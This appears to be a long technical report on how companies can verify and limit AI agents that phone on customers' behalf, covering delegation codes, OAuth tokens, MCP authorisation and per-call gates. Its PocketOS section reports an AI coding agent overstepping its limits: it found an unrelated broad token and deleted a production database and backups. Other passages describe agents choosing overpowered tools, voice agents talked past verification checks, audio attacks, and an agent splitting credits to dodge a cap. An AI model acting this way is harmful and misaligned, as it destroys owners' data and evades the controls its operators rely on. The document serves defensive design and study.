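In OIDC-A, a company's server attests to Maria's consent. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a prototype for identifying agents, instead uses the customer's own private key to sign the credential. The agent's software drafts a document containing the agent's and the user's identifiers, the task, the permitted scope and an expiry date. The user's device then compares her face with a stored template, and the software signs the document if they match. A company that receives it checks the signature against the user's public key on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. It also checks the dates, whether the scope fits the task, and whether the user has revoked the credential.

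The agent must also prove that it is running the code its owner registered. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the inputs. The same technique lets the software prove that two lists of 128 numbers, one from the stored face and one from the camera, are similar enough, without disclosing either list. Each turn of the agent's work produces a further proof that incorporates the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a step unnoticed.

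Registration uses a lot of gas, the unit in which blockchains such as Ethereum charge for work. A simple transfer of money uses 21,000 gas, while Lin and colleagues measured 390,325 for registering a user and 507,763, about 24 times as much as a transfer, for registering an agent. An agent's identifier is computed partly from its code, so a calling service that changed the code of its users' agents every week would also change all their identifiers.

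The proof covers the program around the language model. It can show that a reply came from the model's server, but not that the reply followed Maria's wishes. The telephone company would also have to learn which blockchain user is its customer, because registration deliberately hides her legal name. She could link the two by signing in to the company's app, but then the company could record her grant itself.

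Customer signatures are most developed in payment systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as launched in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates. For purchases the agent will complete alone, an intent mandate sets out what the customer wants it to buy and on what terms. A cart mandate records the customer's approval of particular items at a particular price, which the shop can show if the customer later disputes the payment. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) describes a companion protocol from Proof, an identity company. With x401, a website can ask an agent for evidence of who is behind it, then check the issuer, claim, scope and action before going ahead.

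A billing dispute doesn't fit the shopping format, because there is no cart until the telephone company makes an offer. Maria could still use the same two stages, first signing an instruction that identifies the charge and the deadline, and later approving the specific settlement.

### Getting proof across a phone line

All of these designs assume that the agent and the company can exchange data, but a connected phone call carries only sound. A token with the claims above would be well over a thousand characters long. At two characters a second, an agent would need more than eight minutes to read it out, and one misheard letter would invalidate the signature. Anyone who heard or recorded the call could also reuse the token, because the agent has no way to show that it holds the matching key.

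#### A confirmation in the company's app

The company can contact the customer through a second channel. The GSMA tested this from late 2025 into 2026 with Telefónica Tech (the digital-services arm of the Spanish phone company), TMT ID (a supplier of phone-number data) and Dock Labs (a seller of digital-identity software). In the GSMA's description, a call-centre employee presses a button during the call and the customer's phone shows the question "Are you currently speaking with our customer support team?" The customer unlocks an identity app with a fingerprint or face and taps "Yes". The app returns the answer as an encrypted message, and the mobile network separately confirms the phone number and SIM card. The call centre's automated menu can also send the question, according to Dock Labs' *The Hidden Cost of Call Center Authentication*, so a voice agent answering the call presumably could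 too.

Dock Labs' *Trusted Caller Identity* (2026) reports strong results for software the company sells, but doesn't give the number of participants. Of those who took part, 80% said the software was faster than what they were used to, 67% found it more secure, and all of them would definitely or probably prefer it. Authentication took under 60 seconds on average, compared with three to four minutes by older methods. The GSMA had earlier put the older methods at 30 to 90 seconds, and against that baseline the saving could be close to nothing. The 80% figure is the share of participants who thought the software was faster, but Biometric Update's *Trusted Caller ID with digital wallet and VCs improves call center authentication* (2026) reports it as the share of calls on which authentication became faster.

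The trial involved people phoning for themselves, and its question doesn't work when an agent calls. Maria isn't speaking with customer support, so if she answers truthfully, the company will reject an agent she did send. The question is also weak against fraud. A thief could phone the company as Maria while an accomplice phones her, claiming to be customer support, and she would tap "Yes" in good faith. The notification should instead describe the request, for example "An AI assistant is calling us about your $60 charge. Did you send it?" The accomplice would then have to explain to Maria why an assistant is calling.

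A tap is weak evidence that a person approved something if the agent can make the tap itself. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov points out that a passkey, a login key stored on a device, doesn't show whether a person or an agent gave the approval. iProov sells the live face checks it recommends for this purpose, but the point is sound. An agent running on its own cloud computer can't use the face unlock on Maria's phone, though one running on the phone might be able to.

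The main difficulty is getting the app to customers. Telefónica's British brand, O2, reaches about 70% of its subscribers through its app each month, but few companies have an app that people open so often. The telephone company in the example already confirms address changes in its app, so it would only need to add another kind of notification. Maria also has to be awake and near her phone, which partly defeats the purpose of sending an agent.

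#### A reference code issued beforehand

Maria could instead open the app before the call, select the $60 charge and choose "Let an assistant dispute this". The company records this permission and shows her an eight-digit code to give her agent. The agent enters the code on the keypad, and the company looks up what she allowed. The code can be short because it only points to a record the company already holds. This method works with any calling service, and equally well if Maria's brother makes the call.

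The code shows that someone who was signed in to Maria's account created the grant. Unlike the one-time codes that companies text during a call, it comes with a purpose and a limit. The code doesn't show who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can dispute the charge. An agent that phoned a fake customer-service number would give the code to a thief, and the code would probably also be in the call transcript.

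Companies also have to guard against guessing. Eight digits allow 100 million codes. If 10,000 are active and the system accepts any of them without checking the account, about one guess in 10,000 will succeed, and software can make many calls. If the code works only for Maria's account and locks after three wrong attempts, a thief has three chances in 100 million of guessing it.

The code can also go from the company to the customer, as when someone signs in to a streaming service on a television. The answering agent reads out a code, the calling agent passes it to Maria, and she enters it in the company's app, which shows what the caller has requested. This way, she doesn't have to prepare anything before the call. But fraudsters already persuade people to enter codes from sign-ins the fraudsters started, so the app has to describe the request as clearly as the notification does.

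#### Signed data in the call set-up

The Verifiable Voice Protocol puts a link to evidence of delegation in the SIP message that starts a call, so the telephone company could check the evidence before answering, without involving Maria. One reason to send a link is that many phone systems send SIP messages by a method that limits them to about 1,300 bytes, which makes long tokens a problem here too.

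This route requires the most cooperation, because the calling service, every carrier along the way and the telephone company all have to support it. Maria has no dossier of her own, so the only evidence that she agreed would probably be the calling service's statement.

#### Moving the agent to a web connection

The answering agent could also tell the caller to continue online. Maria's agent would connect to the company's web interface, and Maria would sign in on the company's own page and approve the request. The company would then issue a token limited to the dispute. The agent could sign each request with its own key, so a stolen token would not work without that key. The company could also cancel the token at any time.

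This gives the company the best evidence of the four, and OAuth already covers most of it. But the company has to build an interface that lets outside software dispute a charge, which a large telephone company can afford and a plumber can't. If the interface is unreliable or missing, agents will go back to signing in with the customer's password, a practice NIST warns about.

| Route | When Maria acts | What the calling service needs | Ready for use? |
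|---|---|---|---|
| App confirmation | During the call | Nothing | Yes, with a reworded question |
| Reference code | Before the call | Nothing | Yes |
| Signed call data | Once, in advance | Signing software and evidence for each customer | Trials only |
| Web connection | When she first approves the agent | An agent that can use the interface | Yes, where the company has built one |

A company that wants to start this winter should choose the reference code, with the app confirmation for customers who didn't prepare a code. Neither method requires anything from the firms that make calling agents.

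### Standards and working systems in late 2026

Most formats designed specifically for agents are still drafts or prototypes, though the general standards they build on, such as OAuth, are used across the web. In February, NIST was still asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how companies might identify agents and which information about them was essential. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully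 satisfy all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for consumers as well as companies, followed by a practice guide.

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence means very little. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records George Fletcher telling the OAuth working group in June that he had found 32 agent-related drafts from the previous six months, seven of them about delegation. He had used an AI model to find them and said there was too much for one person to read. Fletcher also argued that OAuth needs a richer way to describe delegation. It now has one field for the person, "sub", and another for whoever acts for them, "act.sub".

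The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has made the most progress. In July they asked the IETF's working group on software identity to adopt it. One participant objected that it conflated definitions, but several others supported it, including one from OpenAI. The group has since adopted the draft, renamed it AIMS, and will continue developing it. It mainly explains how to combine existing protocols and proposes no new ones. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) describes the harder problem for a customer's agent. Existing tokens were built for systems under a single administration, but Maria's agent and the telephone company are under different ones.

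The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people and agents expect more detailed answers from identity systems than those companies have deployed so far can give. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper that the foundation's AI identity group published in October 2025 with South as lead editor, reviews what already works and sets out an agenda for delegated authority. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group on agent identity in July 2026. The group will pass its proposals to standards bodies, so binding international rules are some way off. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia and China plan official identity systems for agents.

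Some verification products already work. According to Dock Labs, Barclays uses its own app to confirm callers. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a service from Dai Nippon Printing that gives shopping agents signed credentials showing whom they act for. It also describes 1Password's tool for Claude, which fills in a password after the user approves by fingerprint or face. The model never receives the password, but the website still receives a login that looks like the user's own. None of these products would let the telephone company recognise Maria's agent on a call.

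### What the proof gives away

A proof of delegation can reveal more than the company needs. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that agent identifiers could let companies track an agent's activity across services, and that delegation chains expose relationships between people and their agents. If Maria's agent used the same identifier with her telephone company, her insurer and her clinic, the three could combine their records. A calling service can prevent this by giving the agent a different identifier for each company, as OpenID Connect already allows for people.

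Some required claims have no obvious use except to give the company an advantage. A telephone company that knows which language model is calling could learn over many disputes which models accept small settlements, and offer them less. Nothing suggests that any company does this, but the telephone company can't use a claim it never receives, and it doesn't need to know the model to decide on a $60 credit.

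Binding Agent ID exposes users more permanently. It hides their names but publishes the link between each user identifier and its agents on a ledger that nobody can erase. Anyone who connects Maria to her identifier once can trace its whole history to her. Even without a ledger, an identity provider that confirms each grant learns which companies she deals with. A reference code from the telephone company avoids this, since the company learns only that its customer wants help with her bill.

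### When a carer or relative arranges the call

Suppose now that the account belongs to Maria's mother, and Maria looks after it. The World Bank distinguishes between the legal ideas of representation, mandate and delegation. Representation is the basis on which one person may act for another, such as parenthood. A mandate is a defined grant of authority, and delegation passes that authority on. Maria's agent may therefore act for her mother only if Maria herself may do so and may delegate the task to software.

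Agent tokens are poorly suited to the first. An OIDC-A chain starts with the original user granting permission, but a mother with advanced dementia can't do that, and Maria's authority would come from a court or from a document signed years earlier. The format has no claim for recording this legal basis. Fletcher mentioned guardianship to the OAuth group as one of the problems it should define before choosing a solution.

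Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service lets an online service check in real time whether somebody may act for another person or organisation. A US telephone company has no comparable national register, so it should keep its own record of who may manage each account, on what basis, until when, and whether that person may use an agent.

In-app confirmation can go wrong here without fraud by the caller. If the notification goes to the mother's phone, she may not understand it, or Maria may hold the phone and approve in her mother's name, in which case they would again be sharing credentials. If Maria has her own login, linked to her mother's account, she confirms as herself and the records show that she did. The company can also end her access without locking out her mother, which matters if a relative is abusing the arrangement. The company still needs to let customers who have neither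 a smartphone nor a helper go through a member of staff.

### Checking Maria's agent

In the original example, where the account is Maria's own, the telephone company could carry out the check as follows:

1. On Thursday evening Maria signs in to the app with her fingerprint, selects the $60 charge and allows an assistant to discuss and dispute it until 6 p.m. on Friday. The app shows her a code.
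2. Her agent calls on Friday afternoon, announces that it is an AI and gives her name. The answering agent uses the phone number only to find her account.
3. The answering agent asks for the code, and the calling agent enters it on the keypad.
4. The company's software, outside the language model, checks that the code belongs to this account, hasn't expired and hasn't been cancelled. It then ties the grant to this call, so nobody can use the code on another call at the same time.
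5. The app tells Maria that an assistant has used her code, and offers a button to stop it.
6. The answering agent discusses the $60 charge and nothing else on the account.

If Maria had forgotten to create a code, the answering agent would send the reworded question to her app at step 3 and wait for her reply. If she didn't reply, it could still note the dispute and offer to call her back on the number in her file, without reading out any part of the bill.

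The company still doesn't know which software is calling, and a thief with a stolen code could have got this far. That risk is tolerable because the thief could only argue for a credit to Maria's own account. If the caller asks to change the contact address, the answering agent has to refuse, even though the code was genuine, because the grant doesn't cover that change.

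## Issuing credentials with narrow permissions

Once the calling agent has entered Maria's code, the telephone company knows what she allows. The company's own answering agent still has to log in to the billing system to read the charge or issue a credit. The credential it uses determines how much damage a mistake or a persuasive caller can do.

Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its current job needs. The quickest way to connect the agent is to give it an employee's login or a permanent key, but both usually grant more than that. An employee's login lets the agent do everything the employee may do, including issuing credits far above $25 and probably changing addresses. As with a customer's shared password, the records wouldn't show who had acted, and the company couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the employee. A permanent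 key belongs to the agent, but it usually opens the whole system, and it works for anyone who copies it until somebody cancels it.

An agent's choice of tool matters much less if its credential doesn't cover the more powerful ones, and instructions to the model are a poor substitute for that limit. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and found this common among mainstream models in eight fields of work. It was more common after a tool had failed temporarily, and written instructions then helped only a little. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

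### The deleted PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours and the company lost a significant amount of data, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

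gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when a credential failed. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It had no permission to delete volumes, so it went looking for another token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token also authorised every other operation in Railway's interface, including deletion. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this.

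The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* is less sympathetic and says that a company should not leave such a key where an agent can find it. It also says that Railway offered only a few scopes, the narrowest of which allowed any action within one environment. PocketOS therefore could not create a token that covered only domains.

If Crane's account is right, the agent's own credential was narrow enough, and the damage came from a broader one that it could also access. The telephone company should therefore keep every credential in software outside the model, which can attach the right one to each tool call. The model then never has a credential to misuse or read out to a caller.

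### What a credential can restrict

| Choice | For Maria's call | Risk if the company leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Issue credits | The agent could also change the contact address |
| Records | Maria's account only | A caller could steer the agent to other customers |
| Amount | $25 per credit | One bad request could cost any sum |
| Intended recipient | The billing system | A system that receives the token could reuse it elsewhere |
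| Lifetime | Ten minutes | A leaked token would stay useful |
| Holder | A key that only the agent's software has | Anyone with a copy could use the token |
| Revocation | A live check before each credit | A cancelled token would work until it expired |

The company can tie a token to one holder with DPoP, an OAuth extension that puts a fingerprint of the holder's public key in the token. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a protocol from the identity company ChainIT, points out that this doesn't stop malicious code inside the agent's own software, because that code can use the key too.

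Revoking a token raises the same problem as checking whether Maria's grant still stands. The billing system must either ask the login server about each token or rely on tokens that expire quickly. Blackburn and colleagues choose between live checks and recent stored results according to risk. Under this approach, the telephone company might let the agent read a charge with any unexpired token but make a live check before issuing a credit.

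*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that least privilege should also cover how much data a tool returns to the model. If the billing tool returns only the disputed charge, with any card number masked, no caller can talk the agent into reading out the rest of the bill.

### From Maria's session to the agent's token

OAuth token exchange is a standard way for a program to trade one token for another, usually a narrower one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the request and the response. For Maria's call it could work as follows:

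1. When the code from the keypad checks out, the company's login server creates a session token for the call. The token identifies Maria and, in a field called "may_act", the answering agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The agent's software sends the login server an exchange request and proves its own identity. The request contains the session token as the "subject token" and the agent's identity token as the "actor token". It also states which system the software wants to use and which permissions it needs there.
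3. The login server validates both tokens, checks that "may_act" matches this agent, and applies company policy. It may refuse, or grant less than the software asked for, in which case it has to say what it granted.
4. The server returns a new token and its lifetime in seconds.
5. The software attaches the new token to its request. The billing system checks the signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time, the holder's key and the limits before it acts.

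The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "phone-company-login",
  "sub": "customer-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "answering-agent-12" },
  "aud": "billing-system",
  "iat": 1796411100,
  "exp": 1796411700,
  "jti": "credit-token-90b7",
  "grant": "dispute-0614",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "account_credit",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "account-4471-02",
    "max_amount_usd": 25
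  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-agent's-key" }
}
```

"sub" is Maria and "act" is the agent acting for her. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are 600 seconds apart. An ordinary OAuth scope is a word such as "credits", with no standard place for an amount, so the example uses "authorization_details" from the Rich Authorization Requests extension. The "grant" field is invented and points to the permission Maria created in the app. The calling agent doesn't appear in the token because the company never established which software was calling.

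The actor token is optional in the standard, but the company should require it. Without it, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which identifies Maria alone, so the billing records would show Maria giving herself a credit.

The standard allows a request to list several permissions and several target systems, and the resulting token carries every permission at every target. If the agent's software requested "read" and "write" for both the billing system and the customer directory, the agent could write to the directory, where the contact address is. The software should request a separate token for each system.

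Second, a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Maria's session doesn't automatically cancel tokens that the agent has already obtained. Unless the company builds that link itself, the button in her app that stops her assistant may take up to ten minutes to work.

### Passing on a weaker credential

Suppose the answering agent asks a second agent, which specialises in reading bills, to find the source of the $60 charge. The second agent doesn't need to issue credits, so the answering agent can give it a credential that doesn't allow this. Passing on a credential weaker than one's own is called attenuation, and a well-designed system makes it impossible to pass on a stronger one.

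With ordinary OAuth, the first agent has to go back to the login server for the weaker token. The server can record the chain of actors by nesting one "act" field inside another, but under the standard, the receiving system must base its decision only on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain across several token exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to describe an agent acting for a user across OAuth's token types. Both drafts propose fixes. These gaps matter little inside the telephone company, which runs its own login server, but much more if the second agent belongs to another firm.

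The Agent Identity Protocol, or AIP, lets an agent narrow a credential's permissions without contacting a server. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines two formats. The compact format is an ordinary signed token of 356 bytes for a single step, such as one agent calling one tool. The chained format is a series of signed blocks, and each holder can add a block but can't alter the existing ones. In the example, the company would sign the first block, which lets the answering agent read Maria's charges and issue credits. The answering agent would sign a second block that lets the bill-reading agent read the charges for two minutes. Every block must include a reason for the delegation, and the first block limits how many times agents may delegate, three by default. When the billing system receives the token, it checks all the blocks together and rejects the token if a later block adds permissions.

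Checking credentials adds too little delay for a caller to notice. Checking a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Over a web connection, a tool call without authentication took 0.301 milliseconds; the compact format added 0.222 and the chained format 0.180. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the identity steps took 2.35 milliseconds of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%.

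All of this ran on one computer, including both ends of the web connection. Prakash has not deployed AIP with real users, between data centres or under sustained load, and lists a comparison with a working OAuth system as future work. The security tests were even more limited. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, six kinds tried 100 times each, but an ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. The other two were delegating too many times and leaving out the reason, both of which break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. AIP doesn't stop a thief from replaying a stolen token before it expires. The first version has no working revocation system and relies on tokens expiring in under an hour.

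### Forty credits of $25

The $25 limit in the example token applies to each credit, and nothing stops the agent from reusing the token for ten minutes. It could issue forty $25 credits, totaling $1,000, and the billing system would accept each one. In a smaller, more likely case, the answering agent could settle the $60 dispute with credits of $25, $25 and $10, and no member of staff would see it. This could happen without any dishonesty, since an agent instructed to resolve disputes might find this workaround by itself.

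AIP has the same gap. A token can include a budget, but the budget is a ceiling for that token, and the system that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents.

The company therefore needs to keep a running total in one place, outside any token. Even that can fail if the software checks the total before updating it, because it may check two simultaneous requests against the same remaining balance. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend $5,000 on each payment and $25,000 a month. With $5,000 left for the month, the agent makes two requests at the same moment for $4,000 each. Both are under the payment limit, and both would pass a simple check of the balance.

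Their protocol prevents this by reserving the money before it gives permission to spend it, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. A ledger handles competing requests one at a time, so the first reserves $4,000 and the second fails because only $1,000 remains. For a $20 credit to Maria, the sequence would be:

1. The agent proposes the credit. The session credential it holds during the call lets it propose credits but never issue them.
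2. The company's software checks the proposal against policy and computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact account, amount and other details.
3. The ledger reserves $20 of the remaining allowance in one indivisible step.
4. The software issues a credential for this credit alone, which expires within seconds or minutes.
5. The billing system computes the digest again from the instruction it has received. If the two match, it marks the credential as used and posts the credit.

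If the agent changed the amount to $25 after step 4, the digests would differ and the credit would fail. If the billing system doesn't reply, the protocol says the software must find out whether the credit went through before trying again, because a retry could pay Maria twice.

A company that adopted this design would change the example token so that it only allowed proposals. It would also have to decide whether to limit credits by account, by agent, or both. A limit of $25 per account per month stops the three-part settlement of Maria's dispute, but forty callers with forty accounts could still collect $1,000. If the company also capped the agent at $500 a day, the ledger would reject the twenty-first caller's credit. That cap would also block valid credits on the day after a billing error, when hundreds of customers have a good claim to one, so requests above it should go to staff.

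*Provable Authority* describes ChainIT's own product and includes no measurements. Its treatment of limits is still persuasive because reserving before spending is an old, well-understood technique. Blackburn and colleagues say the approach doesn't help when an authorised person has been deceived or someone breaks into the system that issues the credentials.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

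The telephone company must also connect the model to the billing system. Many companies do this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that provides tools, such as "issue a credit". The agent's software gets a list of these tools from the server and calls the ones it needs.

The current rules are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a revision dated 28 July. Authorisation is optional. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a stored key. A server on the web that does use authorisation should follow a set of OAuth rules:

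- The agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other.
- A server must not pass a token it has received on to another system. If the MCP server needs to reach the billing system behind it, it has to obtain a separate token, for example through token exchange.
- The software should ask only for the permissions it needs. When it lacks one, the server should refuse and list what is missing, and the software can then request a new token.

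The new token should cover the earlier permissions as well as the missing ones, so permissions accumulate during a call. An agent that read a bill, issued a credit and then asked to change an address could end up with a token for all three. The company can avoid this by putting address changes on a separate server, where the billing token won't work. The rules also allow the required permission to depend on the details of the request, so the billing server could require a different one for credits above $25.

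The Agentic AI Foundation describes the revision's other changes as refinements of ideas long established in OAuth. One of them, in the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), forbids software from reusing one login server's credentials with another server.

### How many servers check

In the largest survey of MCP servers on the internet, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone without authentication, 29.00% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the team sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, left open by mistake. It would have given any visitor more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

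The team found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it could fully test, 325 flaws in total. The most widespread flaws, found on 96.6% of these servers, involved a feature that lets any program register itself with the login server. The July revision keeps that feature only for compatibility with older systems.

Other surveys give very different figures, mainly because they sampled differently. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the internet in July 2026 and found no OAuth on 91.8% of 414 servers. Some of the servers without OAuth may have used keys instead, and servers that an outsider can test are probably laxer than the rest. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found in June 2025 that 63 of 76 reachable servers required authentication. Of these 76 servers, 56 were on one commercial hosting platform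 that requires a login on its customers' behalf, and 53 of those required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Sohail acknowledges that operators who care about security may prefer such a platform, but a secure default very likely helps.

The security company Knostic found 1,862 servers and checked 119 of them by hand, according to Goldberg in *Exposing the Unseen*. None of the 119 required authentication. Prakash misreports this scan as finding no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers, though Knostic did not check the other 1,743 by hand.

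None of these surveys shows how many servers follow the July revision. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports a more urgent problem for the telephone company. Wiz found servers that require no login but use stored credentials to connect to the systems behind them. If the company's MCP server worked that way, anyone who found it could issue credits, however carefully the company had designed Maria's token. To prevent this, the billing system itself has to check the token.

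### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow credentials make some legitimate requests fail. If Maria's agent also asks about a charge on her other line, the answering agent's token doesn't cover that account, and the call stalls or goes to an employee. How often this happens is unclear. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge these systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop, but finds no agreed way to do so.

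A refusal can also cause problems, because agents try more powerful tools after a failure. The PocketOS agent, for example, searched for a token after its credential didn't work. The telephone company's software should therefore follow a refusal with a definite next step, such as passing the call to staff. Under MCP's rules, software should retry only a few times and then treat the refusal as final.

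When an agent requests more access, a person has to decide whether to grant it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that users who must approve each extension of access are likely to approve broad ones to get on with their work. Under MCP's rules, servers should list every missing permission at once, because separate requests mean more interruptions. On a phone call, each interruption could be another notification to Maria, who sent an agent to avoid dealing with the call.

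Short token lifetimes needn't interrupt anyone. Peter Yang's call to Comcast took 25 minutes, so a similar call would need three ten-minute tokens. The software can renew them without asking Maria as long as her grant lasts, and each renewal is a chance to check whether she has cancelled it.

Someone also has to define the permissions, register each tool and keep both up to date. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) proposes a central gateway that authenticates users and agents and issues all the tokens. Each server then needs only shared code to check the tokens, so the company can add a server without building another login system. The gateway also stores and renews tokens, so users aren't prompted repeatedly. But an attacker who took over the gateway could issue tokens for every system behind it.

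The telephone company could probably manage without a gateway at first. Its answering agent reads accounts, issues credits and changes addresses, so half a dozen permissions would cover everything it does. An insurer with hundreds of tools and agents from several outside firms would have far more permissions to maintain, and would benefit much more from a gateway.

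## Placing gates between the agent and its tools

A credential limits what the answering agent can do over a whole call, while a gate decides whether each request should go through. When the agent makes a request, the caller may not have entered a code yet, or Maria may have just withdrawn her permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that software should decide whether to allow each tool call when it is made, instead of trusting an agent for a whole session because it logged in at the start.

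### Why an instruction is not a gate

Written instructions to the model are easier to add than gates but are a weaker control. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested them in 3,300 simulated phone calls to eleven voice agents, each playing a bank's card representative. The instructions told the agents to check the caller's card digits, name, and address or phone number before revealing or changing anything, but no software enforced the check.

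The agents resisted most direct attempts to get past the checks. They passed all 33 calls in which the caller invoked a branch manager, 32 of 33 in which the caller spoke fake instructions to the model, and 29 of 33 in which the caller claimed somebody had already done the checks. They did much worse when the caller wanted something that seemed minor. They passed only 13 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to find out which detail was wrong, and a thief who learns that has one detail left to guess. The bank also required agents to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, but when the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents passed only one of 33 calls.

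How reliably written rules stop attacks also depends on the model. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested eight attacks on 15 models in text, five times each, and counted an attack as refused only if the model refused it every time. The 14 models that faced all eight attacks refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused half. Switching models may therefore make a company's rules less effective, even if the rules stay the same.

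Attackers can also exploit the audio itself. Meyer and colleagues cite AudioHijack, an attack that steers a model through changes to a recording that people don't notice. It targets models that take in sound directly and assumes access to their internals, which an ordinary caller doesn't have.

An agent can act on the wrong voice even when nobody is attacking it. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice systems on simulated calls about utility bills. The systems completed 38.7% of the calls with a quiet background and 8.6% of those with television news playing behind the caller. Some agents answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken.

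Similar problems arise when several real people share a line. *μ-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents shared by two or three people, counts tool calls that conflict with what the speaker wanted or had the authority to request. Success rates for the four agents that could use tools fell by 11 to 24 percentage points once the benchmark disallowed such calls. One agent's score fell from 50% to 26%, so almost half its original successes had involved these calls.

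### What the agent mishears

A model that follows every instruction can still act on the wrong account if the speech recogniser mishears an identifier. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognisers on 300 recordings of people dictating workplace information. The best one recovered 91.8% of the identifiers, amounts, addresses and similar values, and got every value right in 68.7% of the recordings. The typical recogniser recovered 55% of postal addresses and 63% of email addresses. The recogniser with the fewest wrong words came twelfth on exact values, so a company that chooses by word error rate may choose badly.

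These were clear recordings of deliberate speech. On real phone calls to verify patients' insurance benefits, 10% to 13% of extracted values such as names and reference numbers needed correction, according to *Auto Review* (2025). Recognisers have improved since those calls were made in 2024, but even a much lower error rate matters when one wrong digit can open a stranger's account.

Amounts are easier than addresses, but errors in them cost money. For this reason, *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) scores sums of money separately from other words. In Maria's call, "sixteen" and "sixty" sound alike over a poor line, and the model can't detect when it has confused them, so an instruction to be careful with amounts doesn't help much.

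### What happens to a tool call

Suppose the calling agent has entered Maria's code and persuades the answering agent to credit the full $60. The gate handles the request in five steps:

1. The model produces a tool call to credit Maria's account with $60. The company's software passes it to the gate, because the model has no connection of its own to the billing system.
2. The gate collects facts from outside the conversation. The call's record shows which account the caller has verified, what Maria's grant covers, and whether she has cancelled it. The billing system supplies the size of the disputed charge and any credits already issued. The gate doesn't read the transcript.
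3. The gate compares the request with the policy. The amount is above $25 and no employee has approved it.
4. The gate allows, refuses or holds the tool call. Here it holds it and sends the model a short code meaning that the credit is waiting for staff, which the model puts into words for the caller.
5. The gate records the request, the facts, the rule that decided the matter and the outcome.

A caller may convince the model that a supervisor has already agreed, but the gate looks for the approval in the company's own records and refuses if it isn't there. A gate should also refuse whenever it can't get the facts it needs, which engineers call failing closed. If the billing system went down, the answering agent could still take messages and transfer calls but not issue credits.

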